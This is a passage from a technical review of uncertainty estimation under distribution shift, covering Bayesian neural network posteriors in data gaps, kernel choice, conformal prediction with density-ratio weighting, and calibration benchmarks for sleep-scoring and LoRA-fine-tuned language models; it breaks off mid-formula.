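Standard regression benchmarks pick test points at random from the whole dataset, so they rarely test a gap. Foong, Li and colleagues made a harder test by sorting each dataset by one input and holding out the middle third, then repeating this for every input. The change made little difference on several datasets, but some methods failed badly on two. The table gives average log-likelihoods for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function).

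| Method | Naval, random split | Naval, gap | Energy, random split | Energy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 5.48 | −260.3 | −1.12 | −104.5 |
| Mean-field variational | 5.79 | −385.3 | −0.82 | −100.2 |
| Variational with correlated weights | 3.37 | 2.2 | −1.76 | −9.2 |
| Linearised Laplace | 6.40 | −15.7 | −0.82 | −6.5 |

A Gaussian prediction scores about −385 when its typical error is about 28 times its predicted standard deviation. Mean-field inference did as badly as MAP on these gaps, although it looked like one of the better methods on random splits.

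The linearised Laplace method replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the MAP weights and keeps the correlations between weights. Foong, Li and colleagues identify it as the only method that did well on random splits without failing catastrophically on the gaps. But its score of −15.7 on Naval still implies errors of around six predicted standard deviations, so its intervals there were far too narrow. The variational method with correlated weights avoided this on Naval but fit much worse on random splits.

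Narrow error bars in a gap can also misdirect data collection. Foong, Burt and colleagues started with five labelled points from Naval and repeatedly added the point with the highest predicted variance. After 50 additions, exact inference in the infinitely wide one-layer network had a test error of 0.04 with selected points and 0.12 with random ones. The mean-field network's errors were 0.94 with selected points and 0.15 with random ones, on a scale where always predicting zero gives about 1. It selected no points from the clusters near the centre of the data and repeatedly chose points from the outer ones. With four layers, selecting points by variance was no better than selecting them at random (0.31 against 0.32).

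### The exact posterior depends on the kernel

HMC did well in the two-cluster experiments, so accurate sampling might solve the problem. We can check this directly in wide networks, because their posteriors have an exact formula. The output of a wide hidden layer is a sum of many small independent contributions. If the prior variance of each weight is inversely proportional to the width, then by the central limit theorem the prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process as the width grows. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Its kernel $k(x,x')$ is the prior covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$, and depends on the architecture and the weight variances.

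With normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior variance at a new input $x_*$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x_*)\mid D\big)=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^{\top}\big(K+\sigma^2I\big)^{-1}k_*,$$

where $K$ contains the kernel values between training inputs and $k_*$ those between the training inputs and $x_*$. The observed outputs do not appear. Once the kernel and noise level are fixed, the width of the error bars depends only on the positions of the inputs.

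Take noise-free observations at $-1$ and 1 and the squared-exponential kernel $k(x,x')=\exp(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2)$, whose length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the function can vary. The variance at 0 is then

$$1-\frac{2e^{-1/\ell^2}}{1+e^{-2/\ell^2}}.$$

The table compares this kernel with the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and biases of variance 1, at two weight scales $\sigma_w$.

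| Prior | Prior standard deviation at 0 | Posterior standard deviation at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, $\ell=0.5$ | 1 | 0.98 |
| Squared exponential, $\ell=1$ | 1 | 0.59 |
| Squared exponential, $\ell=3$ | 1 | 0.08 |
| ReLU network, $\sigma_w=1$ | 1.22 | 0.29 |
| ReLU network, $\sigma_w=4$ | 3.00 | 2.33 |

All five rows use the same data and exact inference. Suppose both observations are zero and the true function equals 0.5 at the midpoint. The 95% credible interval there is $\pm1.92$ for $\ell=0.5$ and $\pm0.15$ for $\ell=3$, so only the first contains the true value. The observations are more likely under the longer length scale, but only by a factor of 1.7. More points in the clusters would give better evidence about how quickly the function varies there, but the user would still have to assume that it varies as quickly in the gap.

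Data outside the gap can also make the posterior narrow inside it. With $\ell=1$, adding noise-free observations at $-1.5$ and 1.5 lowers the standard deviation at 0 from 0.59 to 0.35, although both new points are farther from 0 than the old ones. Functions drawn from a squared-exponential prior are so smooth that their values on any interval determine them everywhere. The posterior variance in the gap therefore goes to zero as observations fill the two clusters. If the true function has a bump in the gap that this smoothness rules out, the posterior concentrates around the wrong value there.

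### Which networks track distance from the data

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, ask which architectures give exact posteriors whose uncertainty is low near the data and high elsewhere. They identify two helpful properties of a kernel: the prior variance $k(x,x)$ is the same everywhere, and $k(x,x')$ falls as the distance between the inputs grows. Posterior variance is then roughly a constant minus an estimate of the data density, and each training point reduces the variance around it.

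The analogy is only approximate. D'Angelo and Henning write the reduction as a weighted sum of the kernel values at the training points and state that the weights are never negative, but in the four-point example above, the points at $\pm1.5$ each have weight $-0.67$.

The squared-exponential kernel has both properties and the ReLU kernel has neither. For the one-layer ReLU network with $\sigma_w=4$, the prior standard deviation is 3.0 at 0 and 11.7 at $\pm1$. The uncertainty in a gap also depends on the gap's position as well as its width. With $\sigma_w=1$, moving the two observations from $\pm1$ to 9 and 11 lowers the posterior standard deviation at their midpoint from 0.29 to 0.003, even though the gap is just as wide. Most of the network's kinks lie near the origin, so its draws are almost straight lines around 10, and the two observations nearly determine them there.

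D'Angelo and Henning also found that the kernels of networks with other common S-shaped units do not follow Euclidean distance. In one test, 50 training points lay in two concentric rings. Uncertainty rose in the centre and between the rings for the squared-exponential kernel and for a network of bell-shaped units, but not for ReLU networks. This does not contradict the ReLU results of Foong, Burt and colleagues, because the exact posterior of a ReLU network can show raised uncertainty in one gap and little in another.

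Networks with cosine units come close to the squared-exponential kernel. For one input, their kernel is

$$\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\Big(e^{-\sigma_w^2(x-x')^2/2}+e^{-\sigma_w^2(x+x')^2/2-2\sigma_b^2}\Big),$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the bias variance. The last term becomes negligible when the bias variance is large or the inputs are far from zero. What remains, apart from a constant, is a squared-exponential kernel with length scale $1/\sigma_w$. HMC on networks of moderate width gave similar patterns to the infinite-width formulas for all three types of unit.

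### Proposed repairs

*Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (2021) develops the idea behind cosine units. A stationary prior has a covariance that depends only on the difference between two inputs, so it treats a gap around 10 like a gap around 0. The paper shows how the prior on the weights of a one-layer network with periodic units determines the stationary process that the network approaches. In its experiments, these networks performed about as well as others on familiar data and were not overconfident elsewhere. But stationarity alone does not produce wide error bars in a gap. The squared-exponential prior with $\ell=3$ is stationary, yet it gave a standard deviation of 0.08 in the two-point example.

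Another approach, from *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues, 2022), uses a prior over the weights that depends explicitly on the distance between the test input and the training set. Users can apply it after training, whatever method they used to approximate the posterior. The paper reports better results than several baselines in regression and classification, including on benchmarks designed to test predictions away from the data. The concentration theorems in this report do not cover such a prior, because they use one prior for all inputs.

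Users can also choose a Gaussian process with the desired behaviour and then adjust the prior on the weights until the network matches it. D'Angelo and Henning point out that these methods enforce the match only on a set of inputs chosen beforehand. *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (2024) reports the same limit for its method, which learns the activation function as well as the prior. The network matched the target process within the range of the training inputs and could diverge from it outside that range, though periodic units reduced the problem. This is less of an obstacle for a one-dimensional gap, which the user can see and include in the set, than for a dataset of images with thousands of pixels, where nobody can list the gaps.

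More recent work measures distance in a representation that the network learns. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) warns that ordinary networks distort the geometry of their inputs, so two distant inputs may end up with nearly the same features. Its remedy is a bi-Lipschitz penalty, which encourages an encoder $h$ to satisfy

$$c\,\|x-x'\|\le\|h(x)-h(x')\|\le C\,\|x-x'\|$$

for positive constants $c$ and $C$. A local prior then uses distances between the encoded inputs. The paper reports better calibration and a clearer separation of familiar from unfamiliar data.

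Special training may not always be necessary. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) compared a method that uses such training with two linear approximations of an already trained network, one using all its weights and the other only the last layer. The variance of all three increased with distance from the training data. The comparison rescaled each method's uncertainties to run from 0 to 1, so it shows where the error bars widen but not whether they are wide enough to contain the true values.

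### Is distance the right notion of unfamiliarity?

On images, kernels that track distance lose much of their advantage. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to separate pairs of MNIST digits and measured how well their uncertainty distinguished test digits from pictures of clothing. They used the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image receives higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. The squared-exponential kernel with $\ell=5$ scored 0.979 and the one-layer ReLU kernel 0.995. When the unfamiliar images were other digits, the scores fell to 0.892 and 0.884. Some unfamiliar images were closer to the training images, pixel by pixel, than some ordinary test digits were, so no choice of length scale could separate them all.

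Measuring distance between learned features avoids comparing raw pixels but has another problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a classifier trained only on familiar classes is the wrong tool for recognising a different distribution, and calls this a misspecification with no easy fix. An input can have unusual features and still belong to the training distribution. A classifier can also be unsure which familiar label fits an ordinary input, or confident about an input from a different source.

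*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) accepts the general argument but traces part of the failure on one benchmark to its supposedly unfamiliar images, which included a class from training. Correcting this mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326, worse than guessing, to 0.911.

Bayesian methods can still help detect out-of-distribution inputs. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compared five Bayesian detection scores with four deterministic ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The Bayesian scores beat their deterministic counterparts with 5,000 training images or fewer. But as with Kristiadi and colleagues' infinite-feature extension, better detection does not necessarily mean better calibration.

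High uncertainty far from the data can be a disadvantage. D'Angelo and Henning fitted 35 noisy observations of a sine wave with two priors. With a squared-exponential prior, predictions became uncertain away from the data, as detecting unfamiliar inputs requires. With a prior that contained only periodic functions, predictions stayed confident there and the average test error on familiar inputs was lower (0.014 against 0.029), though results varied a lot between runs. The confident extrapolation was justified because the true function was periodic. If a function repeated only within the training range, the same prior would produce confident but wrong predictions outside that range.

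## Interval coverage in engineering data as the shift grows

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested how well 12 methods extrapolate on seven public datasets in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They held back part of the input range and compared the predictions with the outputs measured there. Each method's intervals were meant to contain 95% of new measurements, so coverage here is the share of test measurements that fall inside them. The paper is an October 2026 preprint, and its code is not yet public.

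### Building the shifts

In each dataset, a single shift variable, such as the age of a concrete sample, separates the source data from the hard-shift test data. The models train on a random 70% of the source data, and the other 30% is the in-distribution test set.

| Dataset | Predicted quantity | Source data | Hard-shift test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Compressive strength | Up to 28 days old | Older than 28 days |
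| Energy | Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| CCPP | Output of a power plant | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours |
| Yacht | Hull resistance | Froude number (a scaled speed) up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 |
| Naval | Decay of a ship's turbine compressor | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
| C-MAPSS | Remaining life of a turbofan engine | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults |
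| Air Quality | Carbon monoxide level | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 |

In the first five datasets, the hard-shift inputs lie outside the training support. In C-MAPSS and Air Quality, the inputs overlap with the training inputs, but their relation to the output changes, for instance because sensors age.

The soft shift uses a new source set. In every dataset except C-MAPSS, each row enters it with probability $1/(1+e^{1.5z})$, where $z$ is the standardised shift variable, and the remaining rows form the test set. The chance of entering is 95% for a row two standard deviations below the mean and 5% for a row two standard deviations above it. Both sets cover the full range, but high values dominate the test set. For C-MAPSS, the source set includes a random 20% of the engines from the group with fan faults.

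The Bayesian network in the comparison has two hidden ReLU layers of at most 128 units and a mean-field variational posterior. Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of five networks use similar architectures. The other methods are a Gaussian process, three methods that predict quantiles, a boosted-tree method called NGBoost and four conformal methods. Lawal and colleagues ran every experiment with five random seeds, used at most 3,000 training rows, and tuned each method only on source data.

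### Coverage at each level

The table averages over seeds and datasets. Width is the average interval width as a fraction of the output's full range.

| Method | In distribution | Soft shift | Worst subgroup, soft | Hard shift | Width, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Bayesian network (mean-field) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
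| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| NGBoost | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Boosted-tree quantiles | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Quantile network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformal quantiles | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
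| Weighted conformal quantiles (answered points only) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

In distribution, the Bayesian network, dropout and the ensemble achieved close to 95% coverage without any guarantee, and none fell below 92% on any dataset. The Gaussian process fell to 86% on C-MAPSS, possibly because successive readings from an engine are correlated, while the model assumes independent noise.

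Under the soft shift, the Bayesian network's average coverage fell from 96% to 90%, and its coverage in the worst subgroup fell to 81%. The subgroups are bands of a physical variable, such as concrete age or humidity. Most methods covered 5 to 10 percentage points less in their worst subgroup than on average, but part of this gap is due to chance. With four subgroups of 50 points each, even a method with a true coverage of exactly 95% in every subgroup would have an average measured coverage of about 92% in its worst one.

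Under the hard shift, errors grew much faster than intervals. The Bayesian network's typical error rose from 6% of the output range in distribution to 30%. Its intervals extended only about 15% of the range to either side on average, but covering normally distributed errors of that size would require about 59%. Conformal quantiles, which don't model epistemic uncertainty, had similar widths and coverage.

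The ensemble's intervals were more informative than its coverage of 0.60 suggests. Their width had a median rank correlation of 0.65 with the error, so they tended to be wider where the error was larger. Rescaling the intervals might therefore help, but Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor fitted on source data would work under shift.

### The kernel's role in extrapolation

Coverage averaged 0.46 on the five extrapolation datasets and 0.81 on the other two, across the 11 methods that always give a finite interval. Among these 11, the Gaussian-process methods had the highest overall hard-shift coverage because their intervals widened away from the data, by an amount that depended on the kernel. On Naval, a squared-exponential kernel covered every test point with intervals twice as wide as the output's range. Tuning replaced it with kernels that allow rougher functions, and coverage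 fell to 0.80. On Energy, retuning the kernel raised coverage from 0.08 to 0.48.

Results on held-out source data did not predict how well the methods extrapolated, as the earlier two-weight example would suggest. Across all the tuned methods, improvements on held-out source data had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with improvements under the hard shift, compared with 0.40 under the soft shift and 0.33 on the in-distribution test.

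On Air Quality the ranking reversed, and the Gaussian-process methods had the lowest coverage, at 0.71 to 0.72. The winter inputs were close to the training inputs, so a method whose uncertainty depends on distance would widen its intervals only slightly.

These figures do not test the concentration theorems directly. The Bayesian network is small and mean-field, and nobody sampled its exact posterior, so the benchmark cannot separate the failings of the approximation from those of the posterior. The Gaussian process gives some indirect evidence. It used the exact posterior formula on Energy, which has only 370 training rows, yet its coverage was still far below 95% with either kernel, so accurate inference did not compensate for an unsuitable prior.

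The shifts are also artificial, with one threshold and one steepness per dataset. Three datasets come from simulators, and only Air Quality records a real deployment over time. The test for differences in interval quality between methods under the hard shift gave $p=0.63$, but seven datasets are too few to conclude that the methods are equally good.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage without a prior or any assumption about the true function. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe its simplest form, split conformal prediction, in four steps:

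1. Fit any model $\hat f$ on one part of the data.
2. On the remaining $m$ points, the calibration set, compute the absolute errors $|Y_i-\hat f(X_i)|$.
3. Sort these errors and let $\hat q$ be the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(m+1)\rceil$-th smallest, where $1-\alpha$ is the desired coverage.
4. At a new input $x$, report the interval $\hat f(x)\pm\hat q$.

With 99 calibration points and a target of 95%, $\hat q$ is the 95th smallest error. The guarantee requires the calibration points and the new point to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new point's error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the 95 smallest with probability 95%. With fewer than 19 calibration points, the rank required in step 3 exceeds the number of calibration points,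 so the interval must be infinite.

Unlike the concentration theorems, this guarantee holds at any sample size. It also holds when the model fits badly, in which case the intervals are wide. However, it applies to the next measurement rather than to $f_0$, and it holds only on average over inputs and calibration sets. In the benchmark's in-distribution test, all four conformal methods had coverage of at least 0.946 on every dataset.

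Exchangeability can fail even without a shift. On C-MAPSS, Lawal and colleagues calibrated first on whole engines the model had not seen, then on random rows from engines it had partly seen. The model's errors on the random rows were too small, so split conformal coverage on new engines fell from 0.96 to 0.90 overall, and from 0.90 to 0.78 in the worst band of remaining life.

### How a shift breaks the guarantee

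Suppose $\hat f$ is exactly right and the noise has standard deviation 1 in group A and 3 in group B. If 95% of a large calibration set comes from group A, $\hat q$ is about 2.2. Coverage falls to about 75% when half the test points come from group B, and to 54% when all of them do.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound this loss using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For independent data, coverage falls by at most $2d-d^2$, where $d$ is the distance between the calibration and test distributions. A distance of 0.05 can lower coverage by at most about 10 percentage points. When the supports do not overlap, $d=1$ and the bound allows coverage to fall to zero. On Yacht, coverage fell to zero for every tree-based method that always gave an interval,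 including two conformal ones.

Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that coverage at every individual input would survive any covariate shift. But *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that no useful method can guarantee this for all distributions. A method with this guarantee would produce intervals of infinite expected length at every input that has zero probability by itself, which means every input when the inputs are continuous.

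### Weighting by the density ratio

Tibshirani and colleagues instead restore average coverage for one particular covariate shift. With $w=q/p$ as the density ratio, calibration point $i$ receives the weight

$$p_i=\frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}w(X_j)+w(x)},$$

and the test point's own share, $w(x)$ over the same denominator, goes to an error of infinity. The new $\hat q$ is the smallest value such that the errors up to it have at least 95% of the total weight. In the two-group example with half the test points from group B, it rises from 2.2 to about 4.9, which restores 95% coverage.

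The coverage guarantee for weighted conformal prediction requires the true ratio of test to training input densities, and test inputs that lie inside the training support. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on aircraft wing data with a 90% coverage target. A shift they constructed lowered the coverage of unweighted split conformal prediction to 82.2%. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage to 90.8%, and using weights estimated by a classifier that separates calibration inputs from test inputs gave 91.0%.

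Weighting makes the calibration set effectively smaller. A common measure is the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w(X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}.$$

In the two-group example, 1,000 calibration points count as about 190. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where the density ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere. Under a bound that uses only the largest ratio, like the density-ratio bound on the posterior's error, that calibration set counts as about 21 times smaller.

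*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) shows that a shift with a small total variation distance can still have a very large density ratio between test and training inputs. Suppose the training inputs are uniform on the unit square, as are the test inputs except for 5% that fall in a corner square with sides of 0.01. The distance is about 0.05, but the ratio in the corner is about 501. A calibration set of 1,000 points would usually have none in the corner, and a single point there would receive about a third of the total weight. Wang and Goel therefore cap the ratio while estimating it and aim for slightly higher coverage to offset the resulting bias. They prove a guarantee for the particular calibration set in hand, but it requires a suitable class of candidate ratios.

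### Abstention

If the test point's own share of the weight exceeds 5%, the finite errors hold less than 95% of the weight and the interval is infinite, which Lawal and colleagues count as an abstention. Under the soft shift, their weighted method abstained on 76% of points for Yacht, 54% for Energy and 26% for Concrete, where the effective sample sizes were 7, 12 and 38. It abstained on at most 1% of points in each of the other four datasets. Replacing the estimated weights with exact ones raised abstention from 26% to 28% across six datasets, so estimation error was not the main cause. Small calibration sets can cause abstention even without a shift. Yacht's effective sample size was then 19, the minimum for a finite interval with equal weights, and the method abstained on 31% of points.

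Under the hard shift, the weighted method abstained on an average of 98% of points across the extrapolation datasets. This was a sensible response, and none of the Bayesian methods in the benchmark produced it. But the weighted method had an advantage because its classifier was given the unlabelled test inputs in advance, which would not be possible in a system that receives inputs one at a time.

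Lawal and colleagues recommend monitoring the effective sample size, but their results show that it can fail to reveal extrapolation. For Concrete, it rose from 38 under the soft shift to 60 under the hard one, yet abstention rose from 26% to 97%. The effective sample size depends only on the calibration points' weights, whereas abstention depends on the test point's weight relative to theirs. Users should therefore monitor the test point's share of the total weight.

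Abstention does not guarantee coverage on the remaining points either, because the theorem counts an infinite interval as a success. On Concrete under the hard shift, the method gave finite intervals for 3% of points, about eight per seed, and covered only 67% of them. Counting the abstentions as covered would raise coverage to 99% of all points.

The relation between inputs and outputs had changed in both C-MAPSS and Air Quality. On C-MAPSS, the method gave intervals for 63% of the hard-shift points, and 97% of those intervals contained the true value. On Air Quality, the figures were 32% and 95%. The theorem does not explain this coverage, because weights based on inputs cannot correct for a change in how outputs depend on inputs.

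## Calibration of image, sleep-stage and language classifiers under shift

In Lawal and colleagues' benchmark, regression intervals lost coverage because errors grew faster than the intervals did. A classifier similarly loses calibration when its accuracy falls faster than its confidence. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019) was an early large-scale test of this. According to *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026), accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both got worse in that test as the shift increased, and deep ensembles were generally among the most robust methods. The later HMC results are consistent with this, since closely sampled posteriors did worse than ensembles on strongly corrupted images.

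Researchers often study shift by corrupting images artificially. Seligmann and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, instead used WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts. Sørensen and colleagues report that combining several separately trained networks often improved accuracy and calibration on these datasets too, but that the gains depended on the task and the architecture.

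Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* that Seligmann and colleagues also introduced signed calibration measures, which separate overconfidence from underconfidence. The ordinary ECE cannot separate them. If two classifiers are both right 80% of the time, and one has confidence 0.9 and the other 0.7, both have an ECE of 0.1. In a system that refers uncertain cases to a doctor, the overconfident classifier would refer too few cases and the underconfident one too many.

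A simple signed measure drops the absolute value from the ECE formula:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big)=\text{mean confidence}-\text{accuracy}.$$

Binning does not affect the signed sum, so errors in opposite directions cancel. A classifier that is overconfident by 0.1 on half its inputs and underconfident by 0.1 on the rest scores zero. A signed measure like this is therefore useful only alongside the ordinary unsigned one.

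### Sleep scoring in unfamiliar animals and laboratories

Sørensen and colleagues trained classifiers to label each four-second window of a rodent's brain and muscle recordings as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The training set had 169 day-long recordings from ordinary laboratory mice, with about 3.5 million labelled windows. The shifted test data came from five other groups of animals: mice with narcolepsy, normal mice from each of two outside laboratories, mutant mice from one of those laboratories, and rats from a third laboratory.

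This is not pure covariate shift. Laboratories have no universally accepted rules for scoring rodent sleep, so they may label the same signal differently. In the four outside groups, one of the three input channels also came from a different kind of electrode.

Sørensen and colleagues used a MAP network as the baseline, in two architectures: the fully convolutional U-Sleep, and CNN-GRU, which adds a recurrent layer. They compared it with temperature scaling and nine methods of approximating or averaging over the posterior. Six of these explore the weights around a single trained solution. For example, stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights reached as training continues, while SWAG fits a normal distribution to those weights and samples from it. Variational gradient descent trains the centre of a normal distribution of fixed width, and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics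 (SGLD) adds noise to gradient descent to imitate posterior sampling. The other three are a deep ensemble of ten networks and two variants, MultiSWA and MultiSWAG, which apply SWA or SWAG to each member.

The table gives the ECE in percentage points. Figures under shift are averages over the five groups, with 95% intervals over training runs.

| Method | U-Sleep, in distribution | U-Sleep, shifted | CNN-GRU, in distribution | CNN-GRU, shifted |
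|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 1.7 | 7.7 ± 4.5 | 1.5 | 7.1 ± 0.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.6 | 7.2 ± 3.9 | 1.5 | 7.1 ± 0.7 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1.7 | 7.7 ± 4.5 | 1.5 | 7.1 ± 0.7 |
| Mean-field variational | 7.3 | 10.0 ± 1.9 | 3.8 | 8.2 ± 1.2 |
| Variational gradient descent | 3.7 | 8.1 ± 3.9 | 2.6 | 7.6 ± 1.6 |
| SGLD | 3.0 | 6.2 ± 0.7 | 1.6 | 6.7 ± 0.6 |
| SWA | 1.4 | 6.3 ± 2.6 | 1.6 | 7.1 ± 1.1 |
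| SWAG | 1.6 | 5.5 ± 1.9 | 2.0 | 7.0 ± 1.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.1 | 4.7 ± 0.8 | 1.4 | 6.6 ± 0.4 |
| MultiSWA | 1.5 | 4.4 ± 0.8 | 1.6 | 7.2 ± 0.2 |
| MultiSWAG | 1.7 | 4.8 ± 0.7 | 2.0 | 7.2 ± 0.2 |

Every method was worse calibrated under shift. With U-Sleep, the ensemble's average ECE was 4.7 points, compared with 7.7 for MAP, although MAP's interval of 3.2 to 12.2 includes the ensemble's average. With CNN-GRU, the ensemble's ECE was only half a point lower than MAP's, and four of the nine methods had a slightly higher ECE than MAP.

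Sørensen and colleagues conclude that averaging generally improves accuracy and calibration under shift. Their main evidence is the log-likelihood and the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. The ensemble lowered the Brier score from 24.2% to 16.2% with U-Sleep and from 21.5% to 18.7% with CNN-GRU. But both measures also improve with accuracy. A perfectly calibrated two-class classifier has a Brier score of 0.32 if its confidence is always 80%, and 0.18 if it is always 90%. The ensemble raised accuracy under shift from 84.6% to 89.0% with U-Sleep and from 86.4% to 88.0% with CNN-GRU, which probably accounts for much of the improvement. The ECE results support the narrower claim that averaging improved calibration with one architecture and barely changed it with the other.

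Last-layer Laplace matched MAP in every column. With 3.5 million labels and a narrow prior, the last-layer posterior is probably so narrow that averaging over it barely changes the predictions. This agrees with the earlier analysis of ReLU classifiers with concentrated last-layer weights.

Mean-field inference had the opposite problem, underconfidence. With U-Sleep, it classified 94.4% of ordinary test windows correctly but had an ECE of 7.3 points. If it was underconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 87%. Under shift, its predictions had more than twice the entropy of MAP's, meaning they spread probability more evenly over the classes, yet its ECE was also higher than MAP's.

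Temperature scaling helped very little, as Ovadia and colleagues had also found. It fits one constant on held-out data from the training distribution, where MAP was already nearly calibrated, so there was little to correct.

### Fine-tuned language models

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adjusts a pre-trained language model without retraining all its weights. It keeps each chosen weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices,

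$$W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and $r=9$, the user trains 73,728 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training on a small dataset can still leave the model badly overconfident. Standard LoRA had an ECE of 30.8 points on WinoGrande-S, a small sentence-completion task, in tests by Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*.

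A common Bayesian remedy is to train LoRA as usual and then fit a Laplace approximation around the trained weights. Bayesian-LoRA instead learns a distribution over a small 9-by-9 matrix for each of the factors $A$ and $B$ during training. A learned linear map expands each draw of that matrix into the full factor, with some added noise. The model averages its predictions over four draws. On one benchmark, training took about 1.23 times as long as with standard LoRA.

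For the shift tests, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They used ARC questions, which are also about science, as small shifts and exam questions on computing, engineering, law and health as large shifts. The table gives the ECE in percentage points.

| Test questions | Standard LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace after training | Bayesian-LoRA |
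|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (no shift) | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 22.2 | 9.4 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Computer science | 34.2 | 16.4 | 14.5 | 11.1 |
| Engineering | 38.4 | 16.1 | 12.8 | 20.4 |
| Law | 35.2 | 22.7 | 23.9 | 16.5 |
| Health | 34.2 | 17.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 |

The Laplace method was better calibrated without a shift and under both small shifts, while Bayesian-LoRA was better calibrated under three of the four large ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that this reversal happened because a correction fitted after training becomes outdated when the questions change a lot. Engineering, the fourth large shift, does not fit this explanation, because the Laplace method was ahead by 7.6 points there.

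Even the lower ECE values are large. Bayesian-LoRA answered 37.9% of the law questions correctly, with an ECE of 16.5 points. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 54%. Consulting an expert only when confidence is below 0.5 would then probably miss many wrong answers.

Temperature scaling, which fits a single constant, achieved most of Bayesian-LoRA's improvement over standard LoRA without a learned posterior. Averaged over the four large shifts, the ECE was 35.5 points for standard LoRA, 18.2 with temperature scaling, 17.2 for the Laplace method and 15.2 for Bayesian-LoRA. Temperature scaling hardly helped in sleep scoring. It probably helped more here because this model was already overconfident on familiar questions, so the constant fitted on them also corrected part of the error on the shifted ones.

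As a control, Lin and colleagues trained Bayesian-LoRA with almost no spread in its distributions. Its ECE on OpenBookQA was 9.8 points, the same as for standard LoRA, compared with 5.7 for the full method. This suggests that the full method's lower ECE comes from the distributions rather than from other details of the training. But the control covers only questions from the training distribution.

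The method's developers ran all these comparisons, using three random seeds. They also found a lower ECE than with ordinary fine-tuning in larger models, of up to 30 billion parameters, but those tests did not include the large shifts. Llama-2-7B is small and old by the standards of 2026, so its calibration may be weak evidence about current systems.

### How far to trust the rankings

Zhan and colleagues tested how often such comparisons give the same result when repeated. They trained six methods, including Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, on random subsets of five regression datasets. For each method and training size from 30 to 500 points, they drew 50 subsets and evaluated every resulting model on the same test set. Their main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole predicted distribution with the observed value; lower scores are better.

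They modelled the score of method $m$ on subset $i$ as

$$y_{m,i}\sim N(\mu_m+\gamma_i,\ \sigma_m^2),$$

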